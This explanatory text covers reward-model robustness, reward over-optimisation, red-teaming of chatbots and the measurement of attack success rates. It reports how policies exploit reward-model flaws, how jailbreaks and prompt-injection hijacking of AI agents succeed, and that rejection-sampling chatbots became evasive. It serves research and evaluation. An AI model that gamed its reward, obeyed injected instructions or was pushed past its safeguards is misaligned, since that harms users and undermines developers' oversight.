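### Rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged

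If a reward model relies on superficial features of its test set, small changes to the text should cause it to make errors. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, none of which should change which response is better. Some added quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others paraphrased the text, introduced typing errors or renamed the variables in a program. The paper tested seven scalar reward models and three judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

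Accuracy dropped for both types and at all sizes, in some cases below the 50% expected by chance. The clearest example is in RewardBench's math problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had evidently learned to favor boxed answers, which raised its score on the original test.

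The scalar reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which model would do best on altered text. Some transformations left the rankings of responses mostly intact but changed their scores drastically. Accuracy would not reveal these changes, which could make reinforcement learning less stable.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to be less sensitive to wording. They paraphrased each training response and added a penalty to the loss:

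```
loss = (r(response) - label)² + 10 × (r(response) - r(paraphrase))²
```

These are the accuracies of an ordinary reward model and the one trained with the penalty:

| RewardBench section | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, transformed | With penalty, original text | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
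| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original text in every section and raised it on the transformed text in every section except safety. Although the training used only paraphrases, it also helped with very different changes, such as added quotation marks. A language model judge preferred responses chosen with the new reward model, or written by a model trained with it, to those obtained with the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

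On the safety pairs, paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.8 points, about twice as much as in the other sections. The penalty reduced this drop to 3.9 points, but the new reward model was less accurate on safety both with and without the transformations. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training data had no explicit safety examples. A smaller drop is therefore not enough reason to choose a reward model for harmlessness.

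These tests don't reproduce how training changes a policy, since nothing in training would push it to put its answers in quotation marks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which repeats the tests on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, also notes that the transformations imitating everyday errors may not perfectly preserve meaning, so some of the lost accuracy may be reasonable. But if a reward model prefers boxed answers, a policy can exploit that preference much more easily than it can learn mathematics.

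### Over-optimisation

A reward model that is accurate on the policy's first responses may not stay accurate as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves further towards high reward-model scores. Its GPT-3 series models are now outdated, but later researchers have kept using the method.

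Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score at each stage. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

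Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

```
best-of-n sampling:       gain = d × (α - β × d)
reinforcement learning:   gain = d × (α - β × log d)
```

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A large α means the true reward rises quickly at first, and a large β means the proxy's errors outweigh the gains sooner. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β - 1) for reinforcement learning.

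For best-of-n sampling, no experiment is needed to find the KL divergence. Rank all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single response is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, but the best of n lands at position u with density n × u^(n-1). The average logarithm of this density is the KL divergence:

```
KL = log n - (n - 1)/n
```

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 - 0.94, or 1.84, lower than Bai and colleagues' simpler formula gives. It grows very slowly with n, reaching 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

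With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would be 0.90 at n = 16 and peak at 1.00 at about n = 148. It would still be 0.95 at n = 1,000 but fall to 0.66 at n = 60,000. In this case, a developer who used best-of-16 sampling would never notice the reward model's problem. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

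Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same gain or damage, so a KL divergence of 10 does not have the same effect in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

In their experiments, a KL penalty only made training settle earlier and did not improve the policy at a given KL divergence, so stopping early would have had the same effect. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

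Larger reward models and more training pairs raised the peak, but the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 pairs. A six-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for developers of larger chatbots, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two small policies from 2022.

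Random noise in the scores can't fully explain the curves. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

```
expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))
```

When the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. The policy's true reward therefore rises more slowly than its proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires something else, such as a systematic error that the policy can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such an error may lower accuracy only slightly on a test set where few responses apologise, but much more once the policy apologises in every response.

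### Later work on over-optimisation

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used Gao and colleagues' method to study ensembles, which combine several reward models so that the policy can't exploit one model's mistakes as easily. Razin and colleagues point out that an ensemble may also reduce the risk of low reward variance, since its models are less likely to all give flat scores to the same responses.

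Training without a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

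```
gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))
```

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because a policy close to its starting point can't strongly favor the best responses, and a developer with few comparisons can't identify them. For best-of-16 sampling with plenty of data, the bound is 1.92 standard deviations. Selecting with a perfect reward model would gain 1.77, the average of the highest of 16 draws, so the bound is fairly tight.

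The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons allows about 0.7 more. Since nobody knows p for a real chatbot, a developer can use the formula to decide how fast to raise the limit but not where to start.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. The highest gold score followed the square root of log M, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99. R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96 when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

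The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely distinguish the proposed curve from log M. For the smallest proxy without noise, R² was 0.992 for the proposed curve and 0.990 for log M, and with noise log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies without noise, the proposed curve fitted significantly better. Under either curve, the benefit of extra data diminishes quickly. The experiments did not test human preferences or train a policy, so they do not show whether the rule applies to reinforcement learning.

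### What else an evaluator can measure

Reward variance is the easiest measure to add to accuracy because it needs no labels. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 training prompts and scored them. An evaluator first has to put the reward models on a common scale, and has to repeat the measurement for every starting policy. For GRPO, it would be more useful to compare the variance with how much paraphrasing a response changes its score, which is a rough measure of the noise.

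On-policy accuracy can be measured on the same responses, but someone has to label the pairs. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, which may be too wide to separate similar reward models. The best and worst of the five reward models in the Pythia-2.8B experiment differed by seven points, and noisy labels would shrink that difference.

Tests with reworded text can reuse the original human labels. If each transformation took the eight minutes that Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2, all 28 would take less than four hours, plus the time to generate the paraphrases.

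An evaluator can check for over-optimisation by using best-of-n sampling with increasing n and having people or an independent judge rate the selected responses. For 500 prompts and n up to 256, the policy would have to write 128,000 responses, but the raters would see at most 2,500 of them for n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. At n = 256, the KL divergence from the original policy is only 4.5 nats. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further than that, so a reward model that passes this test could still fail in training.

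The most direct check is a trial run of reinforcement learning in which independent raters assess saved versions of the policy at intervals. It takes far more resources than the other measurements, but it can show reward rising while quality falls, as in the collapse that Lai and colleagues observed with RRM-32B. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* suggests a possible early warning sign. The policy's hidden states (its internal activations) looked clearly different for over-optimised responses than for normal ones, though the published comparison shows only eight of each.

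For harmlessness, all these measurements depend on the choice of prompts. If the starting policy refuses nearly every harmful request, ten responses to the same request will usually all be refusals. The reward variance may then be low even if the reward model recognises harm well, and the on-policy pairs will contain almost no harmful responses to rank. The evaluator needs prompts that still elicit some harmful responses from the policy.

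## How people and models red-team a chatbot

Some red-teamers look for failures so that the developer can fix them, and others estimate how often failures occur. One harmful conversation is enough to show that a failure exists, however many attempts it took. Estimating the failure rate requires a defined set of attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, and a fixed criterion for success.

It is hard to look for a chatbot's failures and measure how often attacks succeed at the same time. Someone looking for failures should abandon what doesn't work and follow up what does. But if sixty of a hundred attempts are variations on one success, the success rate mostly reflects how long the attacker kept using that approach. Anthropic's short summary of the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues nevertheless lists several uses for red-teaming, including finding specific vulnerabilities, comparing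 safety techniques and supplying training data. The study used the same conversations for all three.

### 38,961 attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked Anthropic's chatbots 38,961 times. Anthropic recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork, where they were paid $20 an hour. The chatbots are now obsolete, but Ganguli and colleagues described their procedure in unusual detail and published the conversations.

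The researchers instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. Workers saw a few example topics but could choose their own. The researchers also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic and write down their plan before starting. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. The researchers assigned chatbots at random, and workers didn't know which one they were attacking.

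Workers saw two replies at every turn, so they had twice as many chances to get a harmful one. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, at least one of two independent replies will be harmful 19% of the time. The workers in the study therefore probably succeeded more often than they would have against a chatbot that gives one reply.

There were twelve chatbots, of four types and three sizes. The table gives the number of attacks on each:

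| Type | Safety measure | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | A reward model picks the two least harmful of 16 replies from the prompted chatbot | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

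Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. That figure is an average across chatbots, and nearly half of the attacks were on the largest prompted chatbot because the researchers needed those conversations to train the reward model. Dividing the attacks differently among the chatbots would have changed the average.

About 50 of the workers carried out about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. When the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated each worker's ability separately, their main comparisons between chatbots still held. The 35% figure still might not apply to another group of workers, who could be better or worse at attacking all the chatbots.

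### Two measures of success

The researchers compared the workers' ratings with the lowest score that a reward model gave to any of the chatbot's replies in a conversation. The two measures agreed on most points:

| Comparison | Workers' ratings | Lowest reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted and plain chatbots | No visible difference | Little difference |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, but level with RLHF at the largest size |
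| Larger RLHF chatbots | No clear trend | Harder to attack |
| Larger chatbots of the other types | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The result for the prompted chatbots surprised the researchers because, in an earlier test with a fixed set of prompts, the same examples of good behaviour had made language models less toxic, especially the largest. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people in a conversation. If so, a chatbot can look safe on a fixed set of prompts and still fail against someone who reacts to its answers.

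Rejection sampling gave the best protection, but the researchers noticed that chatbots using it tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The workers only made attacks, so the study didn't measure how often these chatbots would have evaded harmless questions. Both rejection sampling and RLHF reduced the average harm, but many conversations still received very low harmlessness scores.

### One reward model in three roles

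Ganguli and colleagues used the same reward model, built in three sizes, to choose the rejection-sampling chatbots' replies, train the RLHF chatbots and score all the conversations. They paired each of these chatbots with the reward model of its own size, but don't state which size scored the conversations.

Suppose the reward model's scores were normally distributed noise, and the same scores were used both to select replies and to grade them. The two highest-scoring replies out of 16 would still score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the rejection-sampling chatbot would appear much safer even though selection had not made it safer. But ratings from the workers attacking it would not improve. In the actual study, workers found the rejection-sampling chatbot the hardest to attack. That result doesn't depend on the reward model's grades, so the model must have detected real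 harm.

The improvement of RLHF chatbots with size appears only in the reward model's scores. If the largest reward model scored every conversation, the largest RLHF chatbot had trained on scores from the same model that later graded it. The smaller chatbots had trained on scores from smaller reward models, whose errors were probably somewhat different. This difference alone could make the largest chatbot look safest. If a reward model of the same size as the chatbot scored each conversation instead, the scores came from three different models and are hard to compare across sizes.

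The rejection-sampling chatbots had the same pairing of sizes but showed no trend, so the pairing may not be the whole explanation. But reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors further than choosing among 16 replies can. The workers' ratings are also inconclusive, because their noise could hide a modest trend. The study is therefore good evidence that rejection sampling made these chatbots harder to attack, but much weaker evidence that RLHF works better in larger ones.

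The researchers also used the reward model to score attacks it had been trained on, those against the largest prompted chatbot. In each training pair, it had learned to give the lower score to the reply that the worker picked as more harmful. This might explain why the prompted chatbot looked more harmful than the plain one only at the largest size, a result the researchers call counter-intuitive.

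A separate reward model can reveal some of this inflation. Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs in half, trained reward models on each half, and then trained policies with one set of reward models and evaluated them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed closely early in training, but later the reward models not used to train the policies gave lower scores. They call the experiment inconclusive because both halves could share the same errors.

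This check is especially useful for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that an RLHF policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in their comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. The policy's helpfulness scores were in the normal range.

### What the reviewers and the researchers found

In Ganguli and colleagues' study, three reviewers rated 500 attacks on the largest prompted chatbot and 500 on the largest RLHF chatbot. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised agreement on whether an attack succeeded from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.55. Attackers may judge success slightly differently because they know what they were trying to achieve.

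The formula for kappa is

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

If raters count 35% of the attacks as successes, the share in the whole study, two raters would agree by chance on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of the attacks. A kappa of 0.55 then means that they agree on about 80%, so a second rater would disagree with the first on about one attack in five.

The reviewers also labelled each conversation's topics with up to two of 20 tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Attacks in the last group succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", so the researchers doubt that any fixed list of harms can be complete.

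The 38,961 attacks left large gaps. The chatbots had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic's own staff, who tested the chatbots informally, found a successful type of attack that does not appear in the published data. Some workers reused one request with a few words changed, since Mechanical Turk paid by the task. These near-copies add little to a search for new failures. They also make an estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent attempts.

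To protect reviewers, the researchers let them preview and skip conversations and gave them a shared chat channel with the research team. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, reviewers who disliked the work could have stopped answering the survey or left.

The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. The researchers estimate that engineering and computing would raise the total at least tenfold.

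### Language models as attackers

A language model can write test questions much faster than people can. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Gopher also wrote half a million questions for the test. A smaller version of Gopher, trained as a classifier on human-labelled conversations, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

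The researchers then tried to make the questions more effective, either by showing the question-writing model earlier successes or by training it on them. They also trained it by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the reward. They compared the results with questions that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset:

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Similarity between questions |
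|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no further guidance | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Gopher, shown earlier successes | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Gopher, trained on earlier successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong KL penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium KL penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak KL penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human attackers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

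The similarity measure, Self-BLEU, counts overlapping words and phrases, so a lower score means more varied questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the questions drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model repeatedly targeted one weakness. Fixing that weakness might sharply reduce the success rate, but most of the failures behind the 3.7% would remain.

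Researchers should report how varied the attacks are alongside the success rate, but they rarely do. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported a success rate but only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

Red-team questions can become more effective without becoming less varied. Perez and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher write questions after showing it earlier ones that had drawn offensive replies, increasingly favoring the most effective examples. As that preference strengthened, the share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while the questions' similarity score stayed at about 33. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 6.8% to 36.1%, so the questions revealed less about how the chatbot would treat a polite user.

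Human and machine attackers also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human dataset. Some failures had a clear remedy. For instance, the chatbot repeated an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in its training data, and a developer could delete those copies.

By changing the instruction to the question-writing model, Perez and colleagues could test for other kinds of harm:

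- **Copied text.** In 1,709 replies to the original half-million questions, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In 821 of them, the passage occurred only once in that data.
- **Contact details.** Among 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a number. The training data contained 479 of these numbers, including about 200 helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave in the wrong context. Questions about home addresses produced only one address, apparently invented.
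- **Bias.** The chatbot was more often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspected the written instructions that described how it should behave.
- **Long conversations.** In adversarial conversations of up to eight exchanges, the share of offensive replies tended to rise, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

Perez and colleagues take a lack of failures as evidence of low risk only for the kind of question they tested. The single home address is therefore reassuring about direct questions, but not about other ways an address might come up.

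The 3.7% estimate is uncertain because the classifier matched the human labels on 84.5% of its test examples. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the inoffensive replies, nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms, and the estimated rate would be more than twice the true one. These errors would matter little to someone looking for failures, who can read the flagged replies and discard the mistakes, as the researchers recommend. But the classifier also missed some offensive replies, and checking only the flagged ones would not find them.

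The researchers noticed a large bias in the classifier, which initially flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. In its training data, human attackers always spoke first and were more often offensive, so it had learned to associate opening messages with offensiveness. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

### Who red-teams now

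Developers still do much of the red-teaming, and they have advantages over outsiders. Perez and colleagues point out that developers can test a model before release, without limits on use, and can inspect its internal workings and training data. An outsider who gets a phone number from a chatbot can't easily tell whether it came from private training data. But outsiders need only one successful attack, and they may think of harms that the developer overlooked.

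Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI describes internal and external tests, automated red-teaming with its latest in-house attackers, and regression tests, which repeat attacks found in earlier rounds. Regression tests can show that old failures are still fixed, but they don't measure how common new failures are.

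In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, and refused fewer harmless ones. Such a comparison can mislead if the requests were chosen because they defeated the older model. Some will have succeeded by chance, so a new model that is no safer will appear to do better on them.

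Developers also hire outside testers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* lists the security company Gray Swan and the research organisation METR among the outside partners for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For OpenAI's models it lists METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, among others. Some of these organisations mainly test what a model can do or whether it deceives people, so not all of this work is red-teaming for harmlessness.

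The staffing is similarly mixed in China. *Organization Matters* (2025) is an interview study of 17 people there who do red-teaming or work closely with it. The interviewees include in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers, product managers, university researchers and employees of independent testing companies. Two of them worked on government projects, as interns or outside experts.

Members of the public can take part through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting failures. One of Anthropic's system cards includes a live bug bounty among its tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Participants have little reason to record attacks that don't work, so a bounty is better for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur.

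Some red-teamers fall between insiders and the public because they work for government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI announcement, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture. It later red-teamed the released product and found new vulnerabilities. One Anthropic system card lists red-teaming with CAISI among its tests for biological risks.

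The institutes also test what models can do, which is different from testing whether a chatbot will refuse. For example, Anthropic reports that AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 included both kinds of test. In the test of safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The experts took six hours to develop it, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. That time gives a rough idea of the skill and effort required, but not of how many attackers would succeed. OpenAI produced a fix, but a configuration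 problem prevented AISI from verifying it.

Outsiders usually have to rely on summaries of red-teaming results. Ganguli and colleagues released their conversations with the workers' ratings and the reward model's scores, so other researchers can count the successful attacks again under a different criterion. They kept the reward model private. They warned that most organisations have strong reasons not to share red-teaming data, which can be offensive, embarrassing to the company and useful for training a harmful model. They consulted academics and representatives of three other companies before publishing, but would have preferred a neutral forum for deciding whether to publish.

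## What an attack success rate estimates

Another team could take the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues published, count the successes under a stricter criterion and get a rate well below 35%. Both rates could be correct, because they would estimate different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as a poll of 1,000 people estimates a party's support among all voters. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

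### The criterion, the goals and the conditions

The probability that an attack succeeds has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions the attacker works under.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. A tester might count every response that isn't a refusal, or only responses with usable instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues define the criterion as the ruling of an ideal expert who knows exactly which responses are unacceptable. No such expert can read thousands of responses, so testers use a judge instead, which introduces its own errors.

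An attack success rate also depends on which goals are tested, because some are harder to achieve than others, just as some locks are harder to pick. A goal is something harmful that the attacker wants from the chatbot, usually written as a plain request. A test might use 100 goals, which have to represent a larger set, such as everything a company's policy prohibits or all the harmful requests its users actually send.

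An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's conditions, including the number of attempts, the chatbot's settings, and whether the attacker could prepare on the same model.

A government test from January 2025 shows how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker's goals and the test conditions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attempts to use prompt injection to hijack an AI agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. In one simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that red-teamers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. In another part of the test, success rates averaged 57% across five malicious tasks but varied widely between them. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so a different mix would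 have given a different average and a different impression of the danger.

Chouldechova and colleagues see a similar problem when researchers conclude that a chatbot is more vulnerable to one kind of harm than another. The researchers haven't matched the prompts for difficulty, so the test may contain beginner's questions about one topic and graduate-level questions about the other. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets of prompts came from real use, because it would then show the difference in how often the chatbot misbehaves in practice.

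Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities. For example, medical researchers would not compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after an old one. Suppose the treatments are equally good and the same proportion of the remaining patients dies each year. If 40% survive for three years, 54% survive for two, so the new treatment would appear 14 points better.

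### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Problems with the goals are easy to miss because readers rarely see the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues. Chu's team wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI. Even without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the chatbot. In some categories, including adult content, the figure was as high as 94%.

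These figures do not necessarily mean that the chatbots were very unsafe. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering them would not break the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning, including producing material aimed at particular groups of voters. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not break it for two. The other seven were borderline. Many are worded as questions about whether the chatbot *can* do something, not as instructions to do it, and most give no details of the campaign. When asked for a large number of campaign posts, Llama 3 replied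 with questions about what the user wanted. It refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

Chu's team had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. A chatbot could produce an 80% attack success rate on these ten prompts by answering the seven borderline ones and one harmless one. The researchers judged the prompts themselves, and some of their verdicts depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign. A stricter reader might call several of the borderline prompts violations, but the rate would still mix them with harmless ones.

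### What gets counted

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, and there are several ways to decide whether an attacker has achieved a goal. Suppose a tester tries three versions of an attack on each of ten goals. The first version works on goals 1 to 4, the second on goals 4 to 6, and the third on goals 7 and 8. The same 30 attempts then give four different rates:

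| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 30 | 30% |
| Goals achieved by the best single version | 40% |
| Goals achieved by at least one version | 80% |
| Goals achieved by every version | 0% |

Researchers don't have settled names for these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu's team used "Top-1" for the kind of rate that is 80% here, while another team used it for the kind that is 40%. The 40% is likely too high an estimate for new goals, because the tester picked the best version by its results on these ten goals.

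Each rate can be useful. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who sees only the best version's result may defend against the four goals it reaches and miss the other four. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is with the strictest rule. Every attempt at a goal has to succeed, so extra attempts can only lower the rate.

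### One attempt or many

Testers most often count a goal as achieved if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^K. Therefore

```
P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 - (1 - p)^K
```

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts, 39.5% over 50 and 98% over 392. The reported success rate can therefore range from 1% to nearly 100% depending on the number of attempts, K, even though the chatbot is equally safe on each attempt.

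Stating K does not fully solve the problem, because p differs between goals. Imagine two chatbots tested on the same 100 goals. Chatbot A has a 50% chance of complying with each of four goals and never complies with the other 96. Chatbot B has a 2% chance of complying with each of the 100. These are their expected success rates:

| Chatbot | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
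| A | 2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| B | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% |

A and B look equally safe on single attempts, but over 50 attempts B fails on about 16 times as many goals as A. A chatbot with a 1% chance of failing per attempt on every goal would have half A's attack success rate on single attempts, but nearly ten times A's rate over 50 attempts.

Real chatbots lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The lower measured rate at 100 attempts suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time.

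How much the success rate grows over many attempts depends mainly on the goals with a very small chance of success per attempt, since attackers achieve the easy ones early. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this for repeated attempts at a set of problems. Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The Text Augmentation attack had a lower success rate than the ADV-LLM attack on a single attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

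### The best of 392 against a single response

Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, a leading attack at the time. They concluded that their method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each percentage estimated. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per goal. If each response had a 0.56% chance of success, whatever the goal, 392 responses would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The researchers suggest a fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries at each goal, using earlier versions of its attack.

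They then tested whether the settings themselves made the chatbot less safe. For each of 100 plain requests, they sampled 49 responses under every setting. Under almost every setting, about 20% of single responses from Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded. The exceptions were at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, which made the chatbot more like B in the example. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings did have some effect of their own there.

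The 20% for plain requests is lower than GCG's 31%, so GCG may have been the stronger attack per response, though the two figures come from different experiments.

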